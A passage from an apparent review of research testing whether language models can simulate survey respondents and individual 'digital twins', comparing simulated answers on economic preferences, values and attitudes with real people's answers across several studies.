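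The statistics directly measure a model's accuracy about groups, not whether it treats individuals acceptably. A model that passes the gap and spread tests is accurate about A and B. Whether it may use that knowledge to decide something for one citizen of A depends on how much the decision could harm her, whether she can correct it and what else the system could have learned. If the correlation within groups is zero, any difference in how the model treats compatriots is arbitrary, and the rest of its treatment depends on nationality alone. Suchecki and Florès similarly accept simulated respondents for comparing broad segments of a population, but not as substitutes for individuals or as a guide to differences within a segment.

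## Testing personas made from country and demographics

The easiest personas to make contain only a few facts, such as age, gender and country. Researchers can write thousands of them from an existing survey, have a model answer the survey's questions as each persona, and compare each simulated answer with the real respondent's.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) tests personas built from the Global Preference Survey (GPS), the 76-country survey described earlier. The researchers turned about 70,000 of its respondents, from 74 countries, into personas. Each prompt stated the respondent's age, gender, region, country and self-rated maths ability, which is the GPS's measure of cognitive skill. The model answered one question at a time in the respondent's own language, without seeing its earlier answers.

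The audit covers eight runs of seven models: DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The researchers ran GPT-4o mini twice, once in local languages and once entirely in English. They collected the answers between August 2024 and October 2025. To limit translation work, they simulated only people who had answered the GPS in their country's most common survey language. This left 510 of Kenya's 1,000 respondents and 288 of Rwanda's, so the simulated samples of multilingual countries are not nationally representative.

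### Age and gender patterns

The audit's most favourable results were for differences between demographic groups. The researchers compared women with men, older people with younger ones, and people with high and low self-rated maths skill on all six GPS preferences. They counted a model as consistent with the survey if both showed a significant difference in the same direction, or if neither showed a significant difference. Models were consistent with the survey in 77.1 percent of cases.

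The models also reproduced much of the pattern in the size of the differences. Across preferences and models, the rank correlation between simulated and real differences was 0.88 for gender and 0.85 for age. These patterns are real: men take more risks than women, for example, and this gap is larger than the one in positive reciprocity. The models may have learned them from the published GPS results, which appeared in leading journals years before the models did.

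A high correlation does not rule out exaggerated group differences. In the GPS, women are more altruistic than men by about 0.1 standard deviations. All eight runs overstated this gap, by an average of 0.06 to 0.45 standard deviations, and seven overstated how much more trusting women are. In most runs, the oldest personas were also noticeably more altruistic than the youngest, although altruism barely changes with age in the GPS.

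For maths skill, the models agreed with the GPS on the direction of the difference in 85.4 percent of comparisons, but the sizes of the simulated and real differences were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). In the GPS, people who rate their maths skill higher score slightly higher on all six preferences, so a model can get every direction right simply by giving these people higher scores on everything. For patience, the GPS regression coefficient on maths skill is 0.03, while the models' coefficients range from 0.17 to 0.29.

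Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real answers was usually positive. Averaged over the eight runs, it was positive in 98.7 percent of countries for risk taking, 97.3 percent for patience, 92.5 percent for altruism, 85.3 percent for negative reciprocity and 83.3 percent for positive reciprocity. For trust, the share was 50.7 percent, about what guessing would produce.

On trust, however, some models did better or worse than chance. GPT-3.5's correlation was positive in 63 of the 74 countries and GPT-4o's in only 16, so GPT-4o was usually wrong about who trusts more. The way the models used maths skill probably explains much of this. Real people who rate themselves better at maths are slightly more trusting, but GPT-4o, both Gemini models and the English run of GPT-4o mini made such personas less trusting. These are the four runs with a positive correlation in fewer than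 half of the countries. They seem to have applied a stereotype that clever people are distrustful.

The simulated answers also varied too little. Within a country, the models produced on average a quarter as many distinct scores as the real respondents, and for altruism only a tenth as many. DeepSeek V3 gave every persona from Botswana the same altruism score. Trust is the fairest comparison because it comes from a single rating from 0 to 10. On that rating, the most varied run, GPT-3.5's, used about seven of the eleven options in a typical country.

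### What the models add to a regression

To find out where the agreement comes from, the researchers regressed people's real answers on the simulated ones. The coefficient is how much higher a person's real answer tends to be when the simulated answer is one unit higher. They repeated the regression controlling for age, gender and maths skill, then for country, then for all four. The table shows the coefficients averaged over the eight runs.

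| Preference | No controls | Country | Demographics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Patience | 0.071 | 0.091 | −0.021 | 0.019 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Altruism | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Trust | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

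The link is weak even without controls. If both sets of answers are measured in standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.09 is also the correlation, and the simulated answers account for less than 1 percent of the variance in the real ones. Part of the reason is that age, gender and maths skill are weak predictors of anyone's preferences, so no method could predict those preferences very well from them.

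Controlling for demographics removes more than three quarters of the link, and also controlling for country lowers the coefficient to 0.014. The simulated answer therefore adds almost nothing once a researcher knows a person's age, gender, maths skill and country.

This result is expected given the prompts. Two women of the same age who live in the same region of Kenya and rate their maths skill equally have identical prompts, so any difference between their simulated answers is random. The model could beat a simple regression only by capturing how the attributes combine (for instance, that gender matters more in one country than in another) or how regions within a country differ, which the regression doesn't control for. A coefficient of 0.014 suggests that the models captured little of this, or that the randomness in their answers obscured it.

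The regression therefore shows that the models' answers with these personas added little to what a few control variables already predict. It can't show whether a model can capture what distinguishes one individual from another, because the prompts gave only country and demographics. A model might do much better with a person's life history or past choices.

The country column shows another weakness. Removing the differences between countries did not weaken the link on average, although it should have if the models' answers had reflected which countries are more altruistic or more patient.

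### Country averages

The researchers also grouped people by whether their country scores high or low on 15 published cultural scales, such as individualism and long-term orientation. The models were consistent with the survey in only 49.6 percent of these comparisons. Because "consistent" also depends on statistical significance, guessing would not necessarily produce 50 percent. If only the direction of each difference counts, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the models were right 57.9 percent of the time for culture and 78.5 percent for demographics. The cultural scales overlap and all rest on the same countries, so the models' small advantage over guessing on culture is uncertain.

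Small samples don't explain this failure. When the researchers split each country's personas randomly in half, the two sets of country averages had a reliability of 0.99. The models portrayed countries consistently, but many of those portrayals were wrong.

The runs were often wrong in different ways. On average, two runs agreed closely about demographic differences, with a correlation of 0.82, but much less about cultural ones, at 0.30. A researcher who switched models would therefore find roughly the same differences between men and women, but different ones between cultures.

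The errors would mislead anyone who used simulated respondents to study why countries differ. The researchers tried to reproduce 35 country-level findings from the GPS literature. GPT-4o reproduced 13, GPT-4o mini reproduced one, and the success rate across all runs was about one in five, compared with 65 percent for 18 findings about individuals. One of the best-known country-level findings is that people in richer countries are more patient (a correlation of 0.63). In the simulations, this correlation ranged from −0.29 for GPT-3.5 to 0.29 for GPT-4o. Real people also tend to report more trust the farther their country is from the equator (0.28), but GPT-4o's personas reported less (−0.52).

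GPT-4o mini reproduced seven country-level findings in English and one in the local languages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language because, due to a programming error, the local-language run discarded every self-rating of 0 and prompted the model again until it gave another number.

The simulations matched people slightly better in richer countries. In a country ten times as rich as another, the within-country correlation was about 0.02 higher. The correlation had no clear relationship with a country's population or number of internet users.

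Models may have learned more about richer countries because more has been written about them. The higher correlation in those countries is weak evidence for this, because real gender differences in preferences are larger there. A model that applied the same gender gap everywhere would match individuals better where the real gap is large, even if it had learned nothing about the country. The models' country averages are better evidence, because they were also closer to the real ones in richer countries, and a constant gender gap can't easily explain that.

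The same reasoning weakens one of the audit's claims about gender. Compared with the survey, the models overstated women's altruism most in countries with strong gender stereotypes. The researchers take this as a sign that models encode local gender norms. But in most runs, the simulated gender gap had no clear relationship with the strength of local stereotypes. The overstatement can grow because the real gap is smaller in less equal countries. Only the English run of GPT-4o mini gives the claim much support.

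### A lookup table against four newer models

The regression shows how little the models add to demographics, but not whether they predict better than demographics alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with their lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with a given profile. The comparison covered 63 countries and used 16 World Values Survey questions on corruption, immigration, religion and similar topics, so the results are about values, not behaviour in games.

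The lookup table predicted 38.8 percent of people's answers exactly. When asked for a single answer, the models predicted between 17.0 percent (Haiku 4.5) and 24.9 percent (Llama 3.3 70B). They were still less accurate than the table when asked for a probability for each option, and the gap ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points across both formats. On a survey of American attitudes, the best model tied with the table at about 59 percent.

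Counting only exact matches makes the models look worse than they are, because many World Values Survey questions use ten-point scales. The best model's guesses were nearly as close as the lookup table's, missing the real answer by an average of 1.83 points compared with 1.74, though they were exactly right much less often.

The models did better at describing whole populations, especially when they gave probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the human one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the World Values Survey, the distance was 0.23 to 0.38 when models gave single answers. When they gave probabilities, it was 0.04 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that followed the format reliably. A probability for each option can show disagreement among people with the same profile, which a single answer can't. Researchers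 who only need a population's distribution should therefore ask for probabilities.

All four models also over-determined their answers. In the most extreme case, from the American survey, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variance in people's confidence in banks but up to 67 percent of the variance in the models' answers. Larger models were no better, and Sonnet 4.6 over-determined more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 in both surveys.

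The results for *country* need more caution because the benchmark used only about 90 people per World Values Survey question, spread over 63 countries. With one or two people per country, chance alone can make country seem to explain most of the variance in a model's answers. The human figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from more than 90,000 people. The political example is safer because, with seven political categories and about 100 people, chance would account for only about 6 percent of the variance.

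### Moral values in 48 countries

A simpler test is to ask a model directly what the average person in a country would say. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, using a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers compared estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

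The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about these values, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In most countries the models also underestimated concern for equality and purity.

Zewail and colleagues compare this pattern to people's tendency to see their own group as more virtuous than others. Language doesn't seem to be the cause. When they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, the models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, gave similar results.

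Some of the error may come from how people use rating scales rather than from what they value. If people in one country tend to choose high numbers for almost any statement, they will seem to have more moral concern of every kind, and a model that doesn't account for this habit will underestimate their ratings. The main human sample was recruited online, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people. If their opinions are closer to Western ones than their compatriots' are, a representative sample might differ even more from the models' estimates.

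### Profiles of six small-scale societies

A country's name may be too little information. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja gave a model much more information in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Machiguenga of Peru, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Aché of Paraguay and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

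For each society, a program searched Google for its characteristics, collected text from the results and selected the most relevant passages. A language model then condensed these into a profile of the society's economy, kinship, politics and values. Claude 3 Opus wrote better profiles than GPT-4o. Finally, GPT-3.5 received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society.

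In the dictator and ultimatum games, the agent answered yes or no to each of eleven possible offers, from 0 to 100 percent of a day's wage, rather than naming an amount. The researchers asked each question 100 times per society. They conclude that, where human data exist, the agents' behaviour qualitatively resembles that of real people. The table compares some of their results with the human results they cite.

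| Society | Real average dictator gift | Agent agrees to give nothing | Real rejections in the ultimatum game | Agent rejects offers of 10 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 20–30% | 7% | 24% | 77% |
| Orma | 40–50% | 11% | 4% | 72% |
| Tsimané | 41% | 21% | 0% | 68% |
| Machiguenga | no data | 20% | 5% | 54% |
| Aché | no data | 3% | 0% | 73% |
| Yanomami | no data | 1% | no data | 91% |

In the dictator game, the agents get the order backwards. Among the three societies with human data, the Hadza gave the least and the Tsimané and Orma gave much more. But of the three agents, the Tsimané agent was the most willing to give nothing and the Hadza agent the least. González Bonorino and colleagues note that the agents fit anthropologists' descriptions, in which the Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing and the Tsimané mostly cooperate within families. GPT-3.5 probably played according to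 these descriptions, but the real people didn't.

The dictator results have a more basic problem. Anyone who has to divide a sum must find at least one division acceptable, so 100 coherent dictators would say yes at least 100 times across the eleven offers. The agents said yes between 4 times (Yanomami) and 46 times (Tsimané). In most runs the agent must have refused every division, so those runs provide no gift to compare with a human one. The Yanomami agent's refusals aren't evidence that it is selfish, because a selfish dictator would accept the division that gives the other player nothing.

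The ultimatum game offers slightly more support. Among the societies with human data, the Hadza reject the most offers, and the Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than every other agent except the Yanomami one. The paper's main text describes the difference between the Hadza and Tsimané agents as significant, but the appendix shows that it is not (p = 0.21 before correcting for multiple comparisons). The Tsimané and Aché rejected no offers in the field, while their agents rejected about 70 percent of low offers. The Tsimané agent even rejected an offer of the entire pot in 44 of 100 runs.

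The Hadza agent rejected an offer of 6 dollars out of 10, explaining that accepting would give it more than the proposer and violate Hadza egalitarianism. The model seems to have applied a single word from the profile too literally, which may explain why such rejections happen.

Even a good match would have been hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5's training text probably covers these famous experiments, and a web search for a society could add them to that society's profile. The paper's first version, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), treated the resemblance to human results as validating the potential of language models. The newer version concedes that the test fails the standard requirement that data used to check a model must not be in its training text.

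The agents don't seem to have copied much. The most common real offer among the Machiguenga was 15 percent, while their agent's most popular offer was 60 percent, which it approved 75 times out of 100. Contamination would be a reason to doubt a close match, but it doesn't explain the mismatches.

Differences between the six agents are highly significant (p < 0.001), but this only shows that GPT-3.5 responds differently to six different texts. Running one profile 100 times also doesn't simulate 100 different people. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that each agent represents an average member of a society and that they don't model variation within it.

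The researchers suggest that a much better test would be to record an agent's predictions for a society that nobody has studied and then run the experiment there. The Yanomami would be an obvious choice, since the researchers know of no such experiments with them. The agent said yes to 4 of 1,100 dictator-game questions, which doesn't predict any particular gift, so it would first have to name an amount.

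### From a description to an impression

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence on how a model turns a short description into a number. It uses the trust game, in which a trustee can return money to an investor. Yan, Zhu and Zhu described the investor and measured what share GPT-4.1 expected the trustee to give back, so the description applied to the other player, not the person the model was simulating.

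GPT-4.1 was given the results of five earlier games and predicted the share returned in the next one. Five new results were then generated from its prediction, and the process was repeated 30 times. Because each prompt contains only five games, the predictions gradually move away from the starting data and towards what the model would predict without it. When the prompt said nothing about the investor, GPT-4.1's predictions came the closest of 20 models to human behaviour, where people return about 37 percent. When the prompt described the investor, as anything from "a doctor" to a named public figure, the predicted share ranged from 30 to 45 percent.

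Two impressions predicted most of this variation. Research on stereotypes finds that people judge others largely by warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they are capable). Using four invented investors who were high or low on each, Yan and colleagues estimated the formula

expected share = 0.184 + 0.161*W* + 0.017*C* + 0.086*WC*,

where *W* is warmth and *C* is competence, both from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 rated Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, so the formula predicts a return of 43 percent. It rated Elon Musk 0.40 and 0.99, which gives 30 percent. Across all the realistic descriptions, the formula explained 81 percent of the variance in the model's expectations.

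Warmth matters far more than competence here, as it tends to in human judgments. But the ratings, the formula and the expectations all come from GPT-4.1, so the result shows that the model is consistent with its own impressions but doesn't establish whether they are right. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may treat these investors similarly, but they did not test human players with the same descriptions.

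If personas work in a similar way, this could explain some of the audit's errors. A model that associates women with warmth might make female personas both more altruistic and more trusting, and most of the runs exaggerated both gender differences. Nobody has tested this directly. A researcher could have a model rate the warmth of each GPS persona, then check whether the ratings predict where the model's answers differ from those of the real respondents.

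## Testing personas made from a detailed record of one person

A prompt with Wanjiru's life story, or her answers to hundreds of questions, might distinguish her from other Kenyan teachers her age. Researchers call a simulation built this way a *digital twin* and test it by comparing its answers with the real person's.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues report the most encouraging results. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,052 American adults each talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues put each person's interview transcript,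 about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt and had the model answer as that person.

Park and colleagues' 2024 results with GPT-4o made digital twins famous. Their simulations reproduced people's General Social Survey (GSS) answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and added simulations based on people's other survey answers.

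| Prediction based on | GSS answers matched | Error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Error in games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (GSS) or average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
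| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A detailed record of a person clearly helps predict their answers on the GSS. Predictions from demographics alone are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and survey together closes two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

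The gain also reflects what is specific to the individual. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The simulation based on demographics matched the generic one 75 percent of the time and the real person 61 percent of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey answers matched the generic one 64 percent of the time and the real person 73 percent of the time.

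Some of this success comes from records that contain something close to the answer. In the interviews, participants directly state the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and say enough to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with other questions or with the interview, but outsiders can't check the remaining overlap because the transcripts are private. After collecting the data, three of the researchers cofounded a company that develops such simulations.

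### The same people in economic games

The games were the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the simulations' accuracy as a fraction of people's own consistency was 0.66 on these games and 0.80 on personality. The results from Opus 5.5 are more discouraging, since none of its simulations predicted people's choices appreciably better than the average choice did, and two hours of interview made no significant difference.

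People differ from one another in stable ways that the simulations miss. Two choices by the same person differed by 0.21 on average, but they would have differed by at least 0.28 if each person's choices varied randomly around the average.

The simulations were also more selfish than the real people, even when they were given a person's life story. Park and colleagues scored how far average choices leaned towards the one that earns the most money. People scored 0.013, the demographic simulations 0.042 and the simulations with the full record 0.043.

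Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' game choices. Its error fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Error can fall without the model telling people apart because the average is not the best single guess on this measure. Suppose 70 percent of people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, coded as 1, and the rest defect, coded as 0. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting cooperation for everyone gives 0.30, which is more than a quarter lower.

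Park and colleagues' study is strong evidence that a detailed record improves predictions of Americans' attitudes, but not yet of their social preferences in games. They suggest this is because interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### High accuracy without individual fidelity

A second dataset shows that a simulation can score well while revealing little about individuals. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked a panel of Americans 500 questions in three waves in early 2025. The questions included 19 personality tests, 11 tests of cognitive ability and 10 of economic preferences. A fourth wave repeated 88 questions, and 2,058 people completed all four waves.

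Toubia and colleagues built twins from these records and predicted held-out answers with about 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this score for GPT-4.1-mini and added the missing baseline of predicting the item mean for everyone. The twins reached 89.0 percent of people's own accuracy, less than the 92.6 percent reached by the item mean, which uses no information about the individual.

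The accuracy score rises only slightly when a model captures individual differences. On the repeated questions, people's answers have a standard deviation of about 26 points around the item mean, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average error of about 21 points, or an accuracy of 79. Predicting everything stable about each person would still leave an average error of about 13 points, or an accuracy of 87, which is only eight points higher. A model that explained 5 percent of the variance between people would score about half a point higher than predicting the mean.

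Ahn and colleagues therefore scored twins from four datasets by the squared correlation between real and simulated departures from the item mean.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Squared correlation with individual departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy of digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
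| SocSci210 (210 social science experiments) | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in every dataset. Noise can't explain the low correlations, because the repeated Twin-2K-500 answers show that 61.2 percent of this variance is stable, more than ten times the twins' 5.3 percent.

The twins recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their stable tendencies on particular questions, which make up most of the stable variance. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of these question-specific tendencies.

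### Policy opinions and everything else

The average is a tenth, but the results differ greatly between kinds of question. Ahn and colleagues divided the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions into three sets: people's own support for ten policies, their estimates of the share of the public that supports each policy, and 29 questions covering other tasks. The table shows each quantity as a share of the variance around the item mean.

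| Questions | Stable item-specific variance | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Estimated public support | 33.9% | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| Remaining questions | 49.7% | 0.4% | 25.6% |

The model recovered about a quarter of the stable item-specific variance in people's policy opinions, but less than a hundredth of that variance in the remaining questions. The signal in the election survey also came mainly from two political questions, ideology and party identification, with squared correlations of 21 percent and 19 percent, compared with only 0.05 percent for patriotism.

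The fourth wave repeated only a pricing study and experiments on biases in judgment, not economic games. The ten tests of economic preferences were part of the record used to build the twins. Twin-2K-500 therefore can't show how stable people's social preferences are, or how much of them a twin recovers. For games, the best available results are from Park and colleagues.

### New questions for the same people

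Published surveys and experiments may be in a model's training text, so Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies in the spring of 2025. The studies covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each participant's twin, run on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
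|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation is above zero even with no information about the person because some participants saw different versions of a question. The full record helps to rank people but not to predict what a particular person will say, since it raises the correlation by 0.05 over demographics alone without significantly improving accuracy.

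The twins' answers were also closer to demographic stereotypes than to the answers of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.13 away from the answers of a model given only the person's demographics, and 0.25 away from the person's own answers. Noise in the human answers explains some of the 0.25 distance, but not why the 0.13 distance is so small. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

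Ahn and colleagues broke down the gain from richer personas, using GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. The squared correlation with individual departures rose from 0.10 percent with an empty persona to 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full record. Demographics alone recovered 3.1 points of the question-specific variance, and adding the answers to hundreds of further questions raised this to only 4.3 points. The rest of the gain came from general tendencies, which demographics did not predict at all.

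Newer models did not do better. With the full record and default settings, GPT-5 reached 2.2 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for GPT-4.1. Opus 5.5 has since done clearly better than demographics alone on the GSS, but Park and colleagues gave it different records and easier targets, including survey questions similar to ones in the record. Rerunning the megastudy with a late-2026 model would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

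Opinions were not always the easiest to predict. In the megastudy, the correlations were lower for political outcomes than for questions about personality, conflict and prosocial issues. Perhaps the political judgments in the new studies, such as how people view someone who donates to both parties, follow less directly from a person's ideology than support for a policy does. The correlations were also lower where one answer was more socially desirable. This is a bad sign for simulating generosity, since people often know which answer to a question about sharing sounds better.

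### Why asking again doesn't bring the person back

Suchecki and Florès examined how a model turns a persona into an answer. In October 2026, they built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including country, age, income, health and how important the person considered 21 values, such as tradition or helping others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and Suchecki and Florès compared these answers with the real person's.

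The persona explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. The variance it produced in the models' answers equaled 62% of the total variance in people's answers for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, so it affected both models' answers much more strongly than people's. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with a regression's predictions for a typical person with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

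The answers to different questions were also too closely linked. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the *participation ratio*, an estimate of how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between questions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

For three unrelated questions, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, and the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three answers are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 9/9 = 1. For the 15 survey questions, the ratio was 9.7 for real people, 5.0 for Gemini's simulated people and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's. Real people combine attitudes in ways that the simulated people rarely do.

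One cause seems to be that the models rely on whichever attribute sounds most like the question. On the question about personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the importance of caring for nature accounted for 62 percent of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25 percent in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, the persona explained about half as much variation, and the model relied on a few of the remaining attributes instead.

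Three of the questions concern trust, the survey's closest measure of social preferences. When Gemini's personas were asked whether most people can be trusted, their attributes alone produced more variance than the total variance among real people, and seven times as much as the same attributes explain in real people. Gemini's personas were less trusting than the real respondents by 0.56 standard deviations, while GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by 0.49, so a researcher would draw opposite conclusions about Europeans' trust from the two models.

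Sampling several answers restored little of the missing variety when Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas. The variation between runs equaled only 12 percent of the human variance that the persona leaves unexplained. This variation is noise, so it contains no information about the person.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Another remedy is *fine-tuning*, further training that changes the model itself. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, then used it on the megastudy. The median spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, so the simulated population looked much more realistic. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points, and its average answers moved further from people's. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini recovered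 5.7 points before fine-tuning and 0.5 after.

Socrates, the fine-tuned model in the SocSci210 tests, was trained on 170 experiments, with another 40 held out. One version had a squared correlation of 7.6 percent on the training experiments and 0.7 percent on the held-out ones, where GPT-4o-mini reached 1.8 percent without fine-tuning. This suggests that Socrates learned how people with certain attributes answer particular questions, and that little of this carried over to new questions.

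Fine-tuning can work well when the questions stay the same between training and testing. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' GSS answers and tested it on other participants. With interviews and surveys in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, higher than Opus 5.5's. With only demographics in the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2 percent, so its higher accuracy depended on the detailed records.

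The method of fine-tuning matters too. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested simulations of how well individuals tell true news from false. The correlation between simulated and real individuals was 0.12 without fine-tuning and 0.17 with a standard lightweight method, no clear improvement. Adding a small neural network to the fine-tuned model raised the correlation to 0.37, but prompting the original model one item at a time reached 0.31.

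Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy by making simulated people more alike. In the twelve-country study described earlier, Ziaei found that training on survey answers moved a model towards the most common answer for each persona. Always giving each country's most common answer would have matched 63.2 percent of responses, with no variety within countries.

### Missing information, poor use of it, or post-training

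The low individual fidelity has three possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy. The record may not contain what determines the person's answer, the model may fail to use what the record contains, or post-training may have made the model's answers too uniform.

Researchers can test whether the records lack predictive information by fitting a conventional statistical model to them. Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and trained it on as many as 650 participants' answers to each megastudy question. The correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. XGBoost needed training answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which had seen no answers to those questions. The language model therefore uses the record to some extent, and even a method trained for the task extracted little more information from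 it.

In Twin-2K-500, a regression on the records reached a squared correlation of 15.4 percent, about three times the language model's and a quarter of the stable variance. Another method might find more, so the records may still contain some of the other three quarters. The regression had also seen other people's answers, so the gap between it and the language model doesn't only reflect the model's poor use of the record.

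Giving a model a fact that bears directly on the answer is a better test of whether it uses its information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models a person's true personality profile before having them answer a questionnaire. Many models still stayed close to the average person or to their own default, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. The European personas produced a similar result. Their prompts included the person's country, but country accounted for only 9 percent of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 32 percent in people's answers.

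On the GSS, by contrast, poor use of the record seems to be a minor problem. Decision trees trained on other participants used survey responses and demographics to match 72.6 percent of answers. Opus 5.5 matched 69.3 percent from survey responses without such training.

For economic games, the most likely explanation is that the interviews contain little information about how a person plays. After training on other people's choices, Qwen3.5-27B had an error of 0.24 with the full record and 0.25 with demographics alone. If the interviews contained much of this information, the difference should have been larger after training. But about a thousand participants may be too few for a model to learn a subtle relationship, so the evidence is not conclusive.

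The evidence for the post-training explanation mostly concerns populations rather than individuals. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models better predict the distribution of answers on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do better where people agree. Ziaei also found that post-training reduces the spread of answers. But the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 regained nearly all of the human spread while becoming worse at telling people apart. In the Psych-201 collection of experiments, adding participants' demographics barely improved predictions.

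The megastudy included a small test of whether a model trained to predict human behaviour makes better twins. With a summary of each person's record, that model, Centaur, reached a squared correlation of 0.20 percent, compared with 0.18 percent for Llama. Peng and colleagues caution that their prompt format, or the older Llama model on which Centaur is built, may have lowered its score.

The direct test of post-training would give the same detailed records to a base model and its post-trained version, and compare how well each predicts how a person's answers differ from the item mean. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares such pairs on the distribution of opinions, and notes that studies reporting uniform answers across personas have mainly or only tested post-trained models. The same comparison on people who have played the same games twice would show whether post-training removes information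 about their social preferences or the base model never had it.

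## Conditioning on traits, past choices and internal steering

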